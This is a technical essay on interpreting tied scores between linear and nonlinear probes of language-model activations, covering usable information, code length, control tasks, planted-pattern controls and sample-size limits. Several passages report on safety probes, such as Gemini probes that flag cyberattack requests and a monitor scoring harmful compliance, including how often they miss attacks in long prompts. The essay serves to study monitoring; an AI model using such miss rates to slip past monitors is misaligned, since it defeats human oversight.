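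Their own experiments show how hard it is to train a probe that is close to the best possible one. They compared BERT, an early transformer, with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs of different sizes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. One can in principle work out the word from BERT's activations, so they hold at least as much information about its part of speech as the fastText vector does. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the BERT probe did no better than the fastText probe. In Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, compared with 0.23 for the fastText probe.

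A function of BERT's activations could identify the word, look up its fastText vector and apply the fastText probe. The best possible log loss on BERT is therefore no more than 0.23 bits. Apart from sampling error, even the MLP chosen from a search over 50 had a log loss at least 0.13 bits above the best possible, a shortfall of more than a third of its log loss. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) expresses the error in such a comparison as one probe's shortfall minus the other's, which is also the error when comparing a linear probe with an MLP.

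Pimentel and colleagues accepted that simple probes are useful because they can indicate whether information is in a form that later parts of the network could easily use. Neuroscientists make a similar case for linear decoders. Pimentel and colleagues called this property "ease of extraction" and urged researchers to define it properly. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, since an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units.

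### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition that depends on who is trying to extract the information. Choose a family V of predictive models, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y | ∅) the lowest it can reach with no input. The usable information is

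I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

Their main example is an intercepted encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, it contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because with unlimited computing power you could decrypt it. But it contains almost no usable information for any realistic reader. Decrypting the message creates usable information, and so can the layers of a neural network, even though by the data processing inequality neither creates information in Shannon's sense.

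The XOR of two balanced features is a small example of this. The activations hold one bit of information about the label, and a small MLP can use all of it while linear probes can use none. If the network also writes the product of the two features to its activations, linear probes can use the whole bit too.

When the score is log loss, the population gap is the mutual information minus the information that linear probes can use. A tie is evidence only about the extra information that MLPs of the kind the researchers trained can use, which can be zero even when the population gap is large. For example, a linear probe and a small MLP would both score at chance on a well-encrypted message, so they would tie.

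Under this definition, a tie supports a more modest claim that researchers can test, for example that MLPs with up to 128 hidden units can use no more information about a property than linear probes can. Even this claim is about the best MLP in the family, and the one they trained may be worse. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating usable information from a sample. The bound is looser for more complex families, and halving it typically takes four times as much data. An estimate for MLPs therefore has a weaker guarantee than one for linear probes from the same sample.

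*Conditional probing* (2021) uses the same framework to measure what activations add to a baseline. One probe receives the baseline with zeros in place of the activations, another receives both, and the difference in their log loss estimates the new usable information. Comparing a probe trained only on the baseline with one trained only on the activations can miss this information. For example, if the baseline is one feature of an XOR label and the activations hold the other, neither helps predict the label alone, but an MLP given both gains one bit of information about it, while a linear probe gains none. With word identity as the baseline, this method directly measures what the activations add to it, without random labels.

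The definition is still in use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), for example, notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

### Description length

Voita and Titov measure ease by how many bits it takes to transmit the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, she can use its predictions to shorten the message. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

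Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the method has to account for the cost of learning one. In the online code, Alice sends the first block of labels without any predictions, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, starting from the same random seed, and she uses it to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

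L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

Here is an invented example with 800 labels and two classes. Sending them without a probe would take 800 bits.

| Labels sent | Examples used for training | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 × 1.00 = 100 bits | 100 × 1.00 = 100 bits |
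| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.50 = 50 bits | 100 × 0.90 = 90 bits |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.40 = 80 bits | 200 × 0.60 = 120 bits |
| 401–800 | 400 | 400 × 0.35 = 140 bits | 400 × 0.35 = 140 bits |
| Total | | 370 bits | 450 bits |

The probes tie on the last block, and an ordinary comparison would report only that tie. The code lengths show that the linear probe needed fewer examples to get there. But the total code length can also mislead. The MLP's code length per label was still falling fast at the end while the linear probe's was levelling off, so the MLP might well have pulled ahead with more data. Researchers who want to interpret a tie need the code length for each block as well as the total.

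Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment, using an MLP with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the probe was 97.5% accurate on the real tags and 91.9% on the control task's random tags. The code lengths differed much more, at 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones. On the layer below, which represents words without context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still needed a longer code (302,000 bits compared with 173,000). Of the ten MLP designs tested, eight were more accurate on the random tags at this layer, but the code was always shorter for the real tags.

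Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. On the model's first contextual layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the control task. Real tags are therefore much easier to extract than random ones. Voita and Titov did not compare linear probes with MLPs, so these results don't show whether the real tags need any nonlinear units. Researchers could make that comparison by computing the online code for both kinds of probe.

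### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that a variational code depends on the prior, the assumptions about which weights are likely before training. A researcher can make almost any probe look simple by choosing a different prior. Pimentel and colleagues suggest plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes instead of combining them into one number. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto-optimal probes form a frontier on the plot.

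Accuracy and simplicity have to be considered together. Looking only for accuracy leads back to the perfect probe, which reveals nothing about the network, while the simplest probes can give absurd results if accuracy is ignored. When the probe has to be very simple, a one-hot vector, which has a separate dimension for each word and no information about context, often beats BERT in part-of-speech tagging. This happens because the identity of the word is the most useful thing such a probe can find, and a one-hot vector encodes it directly.

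To compare different kinds of probe, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues measured a probe's complexity by how well it fit its own training data after they shuffled the labels. Shuffling gives each occurrence of a word its own random label, unlike a control task. They trained 50 probes for each combination of language, task and representation. These ranged from linear probes, which have no hidden layers, to probes with five hidden layers, and the first hidden layer had 32 to 1,024 units.

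The simplest probes were about as accurate as the most complex on part-of-speech tagging and on naming the grammatical relation between two given words. This is better evidence than a tie between one linear probe and one MLP, since a single badly trained MLP could not have caused it. But the tasks left little to discover, because looking up each word's label in the training data already gets 86% of the English part-of-speech tags and 68% of the grammatical relations right.

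When they moved to full dependency parsing, where the probe must identify which word each word depends on, more complex probes were more accurate. Hewitt and Liang had found much the same with ELMo. A tie between simple and complex probes on an easy task is therefore weak evidence of how the same network represents harder properties.

### When the network helps with the control task

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a control task, because no network could have learned random labels in advance. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this with GPT-2. They trained probes on a part-of-speech control task, first with the trained model and then with all its weights replaced by random ones. If the control task measured only the probe, the scores should have been the same in both cases.

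| Method | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 48.75% | 35.76% |
| MLP probe | 69.58% | 45.71% |
| Prompting | 74.48% | 7.66% |

The scores of all three methods fell. The prompting method adds a series of learned vectors to the start of the input, leaves the rest of the model frozen, and reads the label from the model's next-token prediction. It was the least selective method on the trained model, which would normally suggest that it relies most on memorisation. But with random weights, it scored only 13% on the real part-of-speech task, barely above always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP scored 48%. Prompting therefore looks like the worst of the three methods by selectivity but the best by the random-model test.

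This is probably because a trained network makes words easy to tell apart, and a probe has to tell them apart before it can memorise their labels. Hewitt and Liang's results also fit this explanation. With the same linear probe, control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 65.2% on the second, where word identity seems harder to read. It was 75.7% on an untrained recurrent layer placed on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

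Selectivity is thus a doubtful way to compare layers or models. The objection weakens the argument about the tie on ELMo less, because both probes there had the same activations to draw on and the MLP still memorised far more. The probes in the GPT-2 experiment are harder to compare, because the logistic regression used only the last layer while the MLP used a learned mixture of layers. The MLP's higher scores (94.0% against 89.6% on real tags) therefore do not show that the information was nonlinear.

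### Selectivity in newer models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied control tasks to 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, in six languages. Their probes predicted a word's lexeme (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. The linear probe was a regularised linear regression, and the MLP probe had 64 hidden units. They subtracted the linear probe's selectivity from the MLP's and called the difference the linear separability gap.

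In English this difference was mostly negative or close to zero, and Li and Subramani conclude that the MLP's extra capacity tends to capture spurious correlations instead of linguistic structure. In Turkish it was positive for several model families, especially for lexemes, which they take as a sign that an MLP can extract additional signal there.

The underlying scores do not support either conclusion very well. The difference in selectivity equals the MLP's lead on the real task minus its lead on the control task, so it can be positive or negative for different reasons. The table gives examples, with the linear probe first and the MLP second. Depth is the layer's position in the network.

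| Model and task | Depth | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Difference in selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, English inflection | 50% | 0.977 / 0.983 | 0.421 / 0.567 | −0.140 |
| BERT-Base, English lexeme | 50% | 0.665 / 0.808 | 0.531 / 0.739 | −0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, English inflection | 25% | 0.969 / 0.956 | 0.486 / 0.368 | +0.105 |
| Goldfish, Turkish lexeme | 25% | 0.973 / 0.536 | 0.965 / 0.351 | +0.177 |
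| Qwen2.5-7B, Turkish lexeme | 50% | 0.878 / 0.639 | 0.875 / 0.511 | +0.125 |

On English lexemes in BERT-Base, the MLP was 14 points more accurate than the linear probe, but its selectivity was lower because its lead on the control task was even larger. Memorisation may account for those 14 points, but the lower selectivity doesn't prove it. The control score measures how well a probe can memorise random labels, not how much it memorises when trained on real ones. Lexemes also suit this method poorly because a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so a probe that has memorised the words will do well on both tasks.

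For Turkish lexemes, the MLP was more selective than the linear probe in 24 of the 30 comparisons that Li and Subramani list (six models at five depths), but less accurate in all 30. In Goldfish, a small model trained only on Turkish, the MLP was 44 points less accurate, and it was more selective only because it trailed by even more on the control task. It had not extracted additional signal. The likely cause is the MLP's size, since the Turkish data contain 3,776 lexemes and 64 hidden units are far too few to copy a linear probe with thousands of classes. The Turkish figures also call for some caution, because the main text describes the linear probe's accuracy on lexemes as falling from 0.95 to 0.25 with depth, which does not match the detailed results.

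The inflection results are more useful because English has only eight categories here, so 64 hidden units are enough for the MLP to reproduce the linear probe. At the middle layer of all 19 English models, the two probes' accuracies were within 0.016 of each other, and both were above 0.92. In most of these models the MLP was also clearly better at memorising random labels, so, as with ELMo, the similar accuracies are not due to the MLP being too small to memorise words.

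## Nonlinear probes that could not have found the pattern

An MLP with enough capacity to memorise thousands of words can still miss a pattern in the activations, because its training went wrong or because its architecture is poorly suited to the pattern. Since a wide enough MLP can reproduce any linear probe, scoring clearly lower than the linear probe is a sign of poor training or overfitting. The same faults can produce a tie, where they are harder to notice.

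### MLPs that fall behind

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, tested whether the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, keeps track of colours and spatial relations. They trained linear probes (logistic regression) and MLP probes (hidden layers of 256 and 128 units) to name a colour or relation in a caption. They then changed that word, for example from "on" to "beneath", and scored each probe by how often it named the new word, minus chance. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on plain word counts.

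| Input | Colour, linear / MLP | Spatial relation, linear / MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.359 / 0.259 | 0.359 / 0.218 |
| CLIP, layer 2 | 0.039 / 0.099 | 0.045 / 0.214 |
| CLIP, layer 10 | 0.027 / 0.072 | 0.057 / 0.053 |
| CLIP, layer 12 (last) | 0.292 / 0.319 | 0.066 / 0.086 |

On word counts, the MLP scored lower than the linear probe, by 0.10 for colours and 0.14 for relations. It had more than enough hidden units to copy the linear probe, since 16 relations need only 32, so it fell short of its own best possible score by at least those amounts, give or take test noise. The same recipe beat the linear probe by 0.17 on relations in layer 2, so an MLP that works well on one kind of input may work badly on another.

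Garg and Shani think it unlikely that the last layer encodes spatial relations nonlinearly, because the MLP gained only 0.02 there. They don't rule it out, and the word-count results are a good reason for caution, because the MLP did much worse than logistic regression on those vectors even though they include the relation word itself.

A nonlinear probe can score about the same as a linear one on accuracy but worse on macro-F1. In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) trained probes on the activations of vision-language models to answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. For Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing logistic regression with an MLP raised average accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% but cut macro-F1 from 82.3% to 71.3%. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the same change lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 80.9% and macro-F1 from 85.9% to 81.1%. They conclude that the relevant medical knowledge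 is "largely linearly separable" within one layer.

The gain of 0.2 points is two or three of the 1,178 test questions. It is also smaller than the difference between two reported results for the same logistic probe, which was 81.9% accurate in the paper's main results. The drop in macro-F1 is much larger, probably because the MLP underpredicted rare answers. Most of the questions have only two options, so the third and fourth positions are seldom correct. If the third option is right for 4% of questions, a probe that never chooses it loses at most 4 points of accuracy, but with three classes it can lose up to 33 points of macro-F1. Logistic regression had a higher macro-F1 on the same activations, so the MLP failed to use available information.

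Nourbakhsh and colleagues also treated the two probes unequally. They standardised the logistic probe's inputs and chose its regularisation by cross-validation over a range of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴, but they describe the MLP only as small. Their conclusion is also in tension with their error analysis, in which they attribute some of the linear probe's mistakes to nonlinear information, for example when a diagnosis of heart failure depends on several visible signs. They could have tested that explanation by scoring a well-tuned MLP separately on those questions.

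### Faults in fitting the probe

Width is the easiest thing to check. An MLP wide enough to copy a linear probe may still be too narrow to fit a nonlinear pattern. Each ReLU unit in a single hidden layer adds at most one bend to the score along any straight line through the activations. If the label switches eight times along that line, the MLP needs at least seven units to match every switch.

Regularisation affects the two probes differently, even when both have the same penalty λ on squared weights. A hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a contributes a · ReLU(w · h) to the score. Doubling w and halving a leaves this contribution unchanged. The penalty is smallest when the two are equally large, and it is then

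(λ/2)(a² + ‖w‖²) = λ|a|‖w‖

The penalty is proportional to the unit's strength, |a|‖w‖. If a weak pattern reduces the loss by less than λ per unit of strength, the penalized loss is lower without the unit, and the MLP does not learn the pattern. In logistic regression, the penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², which is negligible for very small weights, so it shrinks a weak pattern without removing it. A penalty that suits the linear probe may therefore be too strong for the MLP.

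Input scaling matters because plain gradient descent changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. If one activation is typically a hundredth the size of another, its weights change a hundredth as fast, and each change has a hundredth of the effect on the score. The MLP therefore learns from that activation 10,000 times more slowly. Optimisers such as Adam remove one of the two factors of 100 by rescaling the updates for each weight, while standardising the activations removes both.

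Garg and Shani's MLP may have done badly on word counts partly because its input values were small. They scaled each caption's vector to length 1, and a typical caption has five sentences that each contain "a" twice and "is" once. These common words account for most of the vector's length, so a word that occurs once gets a value of only about 0.08.

Early stopping ends training when the score on held-out examples stops improving. Garg and Shani set aside a fifth of the training captions for this and stopped after ten passes without improvement. For spatial relations, the MLP therefore learned from about 960 captions, while logistic regression used all 1,196. Early stopping is especially risky for patterns like XOR, where an MLP may make no visible progress for many passes before it finds the right combination of features.

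Two linear probes of the same form can perform differently if they are trained with different optimisers. The research group EleutherAI trained linear probes on activations averaged over all tokens, and these did better with an optimiser called LBFGS than with AdamW, a common choice for neural networks. On one collection of datasets, the most complex probe that EleutherAI tested always beat these linear probes when they were trained with AdamW, but only usually when they were trained with LBFGS. A badly trained linear baseline can therefore make a nonlinear probe look better than it is, as has happened in hallucination detection.

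A probe's accuracy also depends on its random starting weights. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 100 random starts for each design. Picking the start with the best validation result lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with a median start. Switching from a linear probe to the best design lowered it from 6.4% to 2.5%. Lucky starting weights can't easily explain a gain that large, but in many ties the linear and nonlinear probes differ by less than a point.

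### Polynomial probes

A well-trained MLP may still need far more data than a probe whose form matches the pattern. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) argues for polynomial probes on the grounds that a probe's success should not depend on the coordinates a network happens to use. Suppose a model has final activations h and an output matrix Λ. For any invertible matrix A, a model with activations Ah and output matrix ΛA⁻¹ gives the same outputs. Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, two models with identical outputs can differ at the final layer only in this way, apart from a constant shift that the output biases absorb.

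They therefore require that if a family of probes contains f(h), it also contains f(Ah + b) for every invertible A and every shift b. To keep the probes simple, they also require every probe in the family to be a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. Only polynomials up to some maximum degree meet both requirements. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. If the family contains f(h), it contains the shifted function f(h + b) and the difference between the two. With smaller and smaller shifts, these differences give the derivatives of f, so the family contains those too.
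2. A finite-dimensional family that contains all its own derivatives can consist only of polynomials, exponentials, sines and cosines, and products and sums of these.
3. If it contained exp(h₁), rescaling would bring in exp(2h₁), exp(3h₁) and so on. No finite set of functions can produce them all, so exponentials are out. Sines and cosines fail for the same reason.
4. Mixing coordinates turns one polynomial into others of the same degree. Replacing h₁ with h₁ + h₂, for example, turns h₁² into h₁² + 2h₁h₂ + h₂². One polynomial of the highest degree brings in all the others of that degree, and their derivatives supply the lower degrees.

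Linear probes are the polynomial family of degree 1. MLPs meet the theorem's requirement that a family not depend on the choice of coordinates, since an MLP can absorb any such change into its first layer. MLPs with 128 hidden units fail the other requirement, that the sum of two probes in the family also belong to it, because the sum can need 256 units. The rank-1 probe that Lee and Kondor use in their experiments fails it too, since the sum of two such probes usually has rank 2. Their theorem is a good reason to try polynomial probes but not a reason to reject the alternatives. They also note that earlier layers may have different symmetries from the last one.

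A rank-1 quadratic probe computes

f(h) = (v₁ · h + b₁)(v₂ · h + b₂) + w · h + c

A restricted quadratic probe multiplies two linear readings of the activations and adds an ordinary linear score. For an XOR label, each reading can track one of the two features, and the sign of the product shows whether they agree. With 4,096 activations, this probe has about 12,000 weights, compared with 8.4 million for a full quadratic probe, which has a separate weight for every pair of activations.

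Lee and Kondor tested these probes on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, as "dogs" and "bark" do. They trained 30 linear probes on individual words in three small Pythia language models. They then applied the 30 linear probes to a subject and a verb, and trained a second probe on the resulting 60 scores. The table shows the AUROC of the second probe.

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
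|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The rank-1 probe beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The full quadratic probe can represent any rank-1 probe, but it has 1,891 weights here, compared with about 180 for the rank-1 probe. It overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the training data in every model.

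Lee and Kondor also trained a bilinear probe directly on the activations of the two words. It multiplies every activation of the subject by every activation of the verb, so it can compute the product that the label depends on. But it scored no higher than about 0.76, at least 20 points below the rank-1 probe. A researcher who tried only the bilinear probe would have missed most of the pattern, despite choosing the right kind of nonlinearity.

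These gains came from the second probe comparing the subject with the verb. The model had never processed the two together, because in every pair they came from different sentences. The gains therefore don't show that the models represent agreement nonlinearly. A more natural case is a monitor that looks for responses that comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, which is an XOR of risk and refusal. Given one score for risk and one for refusal, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.906 and a rank-1 probe reached 0.976.

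### A kernel probe for syntax

Earlier work on syntax shows how much the kind of nonlinearity can matter. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, from 2019, looks for a matrix B such that the distance between two words,

r = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖

approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. An algorithm then builds a tree by linking the words that are closest together. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced r with distances based on kernels, functions that measure similarity as if the vectors had first gone through a nonlinear transformation. This adds no weights for the probe to learn. The table shows the percentage of correct links for multilingual BERT.

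| Probe | Basque | English | Finnish | Korean | Tamil | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 58.4 | 58.0 | 59.9 | 68.6 | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Polynomial | 50.1 | 59.7 | 57.1 | 67.6 | 54.4 | 55.3 |
| Sigmoid | 43.1 | 41.6 | 53.1 | 44.5 | 44.3 | 51.8 |
| Radial basis function (RBF) | 61.0 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 61.7 |

White and colleagues found that a probe with an RBF kernel beat the linear probe in all six languages they tested, and they conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. If they had tried only the sigmoid kernel, they would have seen the linear probe do better in every language, and the polynomial kernel alone would have given mixed results.

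The formula for the RBF distance suggests a different explanation. It is

√(2 − 2 exp(−r²/2σ²))

where σ is a constant. This always increases with r. The tree-building algorithm uses only the order of the distances, so for any given matrix B, the linear and RBF probes produce the same tree. The RBF probe therefore can't recover any tree that is out of reach for the linear one, and its advantage must come from learning a better B.

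The likely reason is that the RBF distance can't exceed √2, while words not directly linked are at least two steps apart. The probe can't match those longer distances, so training mainly teaches it to separate linked words from all others, which is what the score rewards. White and colleagues also note that their probe focuses on nearby words. The gain in the measured gap comes from the linear probe's shortfall, not from a population gap.

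### Nonlinearity within and across tokens

An MLP probe usually receives a single activation vector, often from the last token. If the information is only at other tokens, adding hidden layers cannot recover it. In Garg and Shani's experiment, the MLP raised the spatial score at the end of the caption from 0.066 to 0.086. A linear probe on the relation word itself scored 0.930. That probe only had to identify the word at its own position, but the comparison shows how much the choice of token can matter.

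A probe can also read a whole sequence. The simplest design applies a linear probe to each of the n tokens and averages the scores. An attention probe takes a weighted average instead:

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · hⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

An attention probe learns q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which reads the property. In EleutherAI's version, which also takes position into account, the reading of each token is linear and only the weighting is nonlinear. If such a probe beats a plain average over tokens, the signal may still be linear within each token.

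Averaging token scores can hide a few high scores in a long text. Suppose ten tokens in a prompt score 5 and all the others score −0.1. With 100 tokens, the average is 0.41. With 1,000 tokens, it is −0.05. The highest score is 5 in both cases.

Kramár and colleagues faced this problem when they built probes for Google's Gemini models. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts often close to a million tokens long. Their MultiMax probe takes the highest token score for each of several learned directions and adds up these scores. The table shows the results on long prompts.

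| Probe | Attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |

The attention and MultiMax probes in this study pass each token through an MLP first, so their results mix both kinds of nonlinearity. The moving-average probe separates them. It is trained like the plain linear probe, but at test time it takes a moving average of the token scores and uses the highest value. It missed far fewer attacks than the plain linear probe without any nonlinear processing of individual tokens, although part of that improvement came with more false alarms. Training on long prompts also largely fixed the ordinary attention probe, so its form had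 not been the problem.

EleutherAI's attention probe can reproduce a last-token probe by putting all its weight on the final position. Yet on one of EleutherAI's two collections of datasets, attention probes with eight sets of weights were not clearly better than last-token probes. As with MLPs, training is not guaranteed to find a good solution, even when the probe can express one.

### Planting a known pattern

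Researchers can test a nonlinear probe with a positive control. They plant a known nonlinear pattern in the activations from the real experiment, train the probe with the same settings, and check whether it finds the pattern. This differs from a control task, which measures how well a probe memorises random labels.

Lee and Kondor ran a simple control on artificial data. They embedded two random binary features in 64 dimensions and labelled each example by whether the features agreed. A linear probe scored 50.1% and a full quadratic probe scored 100%. In another test, the labels alternated around a circle, switching 2N times. A polynomial of degree N − 1 can change sign at most 2N − 2 times around a circle, so it can't follow these labels. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 scored at chance, and probes of degree N were at least 98.5% accurate. These results confirm that the probes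 work in principle, but real activations contain thousands of other features that can obscure a pattern. Lee and Kondor also recovered the required degree for five logical tasks at several layers of two Pythia models, which is closer to a realistic control.

Suppose researchers have 2,000 labelled activation vectors, and a linear probe and an MLP have tied. They could set up a positive control like this:

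1. Give each example two random features, s₁ and s₂, each equally likely to be −1 or 1.
2. Choose two random directions, u₁ and u₂, and add ε(s₁u₁ + s₂u₂) to each activation vector.
3. Train one linear probe to recover s₁ and another to recover s₂. Adjust ε until they are about as accurate as linear probes for real features of interest, say 80%.
4. Label each example by whether s₁ and s₂ differ, and train the MLP on these labels with the settings of the original experiment.

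As with any balanced XOR label, logistic regression will score at about chance on the new labels. Multiplying the outputs of the two linear probes gives a benchmark for the MLP. The product is right when both are right or both are wrong. If each has accuracy p and their errors are independent, the accuracy of the product is

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 80%, this is 68%. If the MLP also gets about 68%, it would probably have found a similar pattern of that strength in the real data. If it gets 50%, the original tie is no evidence that such a pattern is absent. The researchers can then raise ε to find the weakest pattern that the MLP detects. This test covers only patterns like the planted one, so an MLP that passes might still miss others, such as a label that depends on three features at once.

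A failed control can also help show why the MLP failed. If the MLP succeeds after more passes through the data, the original training was too short. If it succeeds only with more examples, the dataset was too small. Researchers assign the planted labels themselves, so they can generate extra examples from unlabelled text. The misconception probes of Kavuri and colleagues had few training examples and few weight updates, and this test would help tell those two explanations apart.

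## How many training examples a nonlinear pattern needs

An MLP probe that misses a planted pattern may have had too few training examples. Learning theory gives rough estimates of how many it needs, and for activations with thousands of dimensions, these are often far larger than the datasets researchers use for probing. A linear and a nonlinear probe can therefore score about the same even on a strongly nonlinear pattern.

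### Cover's counting theorem

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. Take n points in d dimensions and label each one 0 or 1, which gives 2ⁿ possible labellings. A labelling is linearly separable if some hyperplane (a flat boundary) through the origin has all the 1s on one side and all the 0s on the other. Cover assumed that the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of separable labellings is then

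C(n, d) = 2 Σᵢ (n − 1 choose i)

where i runs from 0 to d − 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves this by adding one point at a time:

1. Start with a separable labelling of n points and add a new point. If one of the separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways.
2. If none does, every separating hyperplane has the new point on the same side, and the labelling extends in only one way.
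3. There are C(n, d − 1) labellings of the first kind, because forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension.

This gives C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1), and applying it repeatedly leads to the formula.

A linear probe also has a constant term, which counts as one extra dimension. For the four corners of a square, the formula therefore gives C(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labellings that a linear probe can fit, out of 16. The other two are XOR and its reverse. With one more dimension the count rises to 16, so a linear probe can fit even XOR once the four points no longer lie in a plane.

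If n is no larger than d, the sum contains every possible term and equals 2ⁿ, so every labelling is separable. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) derives the other well-known case, n = 2d, where exactly half of the labellings are separable. In high dimensions, the separable fraction falls steeply around that point. For d = 2,304, Orhan's approximation to the formula gives 99.9% at 4,400 examples and 0.3% at 4,800.

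In their misconception study, Kavuri and colleagues trained each probe on about 450 examples. The activations of one of the models they used, Gemma-2-2B, have 2,304 dimensions. If the 450 activation vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe with weak enough regularisation can fit any two-class labelling of them with no errors. There are about 10¹³⁵ such labellings, including random ones and the XOR of any two features. An MLP can't improve on zero errors, so comparing the two probes' training errors can't show that a pattern needs a curved boundary.

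The training labels also say little about new examples. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, return to another of Cover's questions, which is whether the training labels settle the label of a new point. The new point is ambiguous if one linear classifier that fits the training set gives it a 1 and another gives it a 0. Among all separable labellings of the training set, the share that leaves the point ambiguous is

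C(n, d − 1) / C(n, d)

This equals 1 whenever n is below d, and is still about one in nine at ten examples per dimension. With fewer examples than dimensions, many fits to the training data are perfect, so the test score depends on which one training produces, usually one with small weights. An MLP has even more perfect fits, and training may not produce one with the right curvature.

### Counting weights

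A linear function of 4,096 activations has 4,096 weights and a constant. A quadratic function also needs a weight for each square and for each product of two activations, which adds

d(d + 1)/2 = 8,390,656

more. The terms of degree 3 number about 11.5 billion.

Each training label provides roughly one equation for these weights. In 2,304 dimensions, 450 equations constrain about a fifth of the ways the linear weights can vary, but only about one part in 5,900 for the 2,655,360 quadratic weights. A small sample can therefore give a rough but useful estimate of a linear pattern while containing almost no information about a general quadratic one.

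The count overstates the difficulty of simple patterns. The XOR of two features depends on a single product of two directions, and specifying those directions takes only about 2d numbers (8,192 here). If each feature had its own activation, a researcher would only need to find the right pair among 8.4 million. Identifying that pair takes 23 bits of information, and a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit, so a search through all pairs might succeed with a few dozen examples.

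Features usually lie along directions that mix many activations, so a search over single activations would miss them. Most probes don't rely on features sitting in single activations. Logistic regression with the usual penalty is rotation-invariant, so rotating all the activation vectors in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. An MLP trained by plain gradient descent is also rotation-invariant, on average over its random starting weights. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, points out that rotation-invariant algorithms need about d examples to learn an XOR label in d dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, when the inputs vary equally in every direction. A method that has to estimate every quadratic weight needs closer to d², which is about 17 million for 4,096 dimensions.

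### Nonlinear probes that learn only linear rules

The clearest results on the harder end of this range concern kernel methods. These predict the label of a new example from its similarity to each training example,

f(h) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(h, hᵢ)

where k is a fixed kernel and training sets the weights aᵢ. The kernel is rotation-invariant if it depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and their dot product. The RBF kernel is an example. A full quadratic probe with a suitably scaled penalty on squared weights is also a method of this kind.

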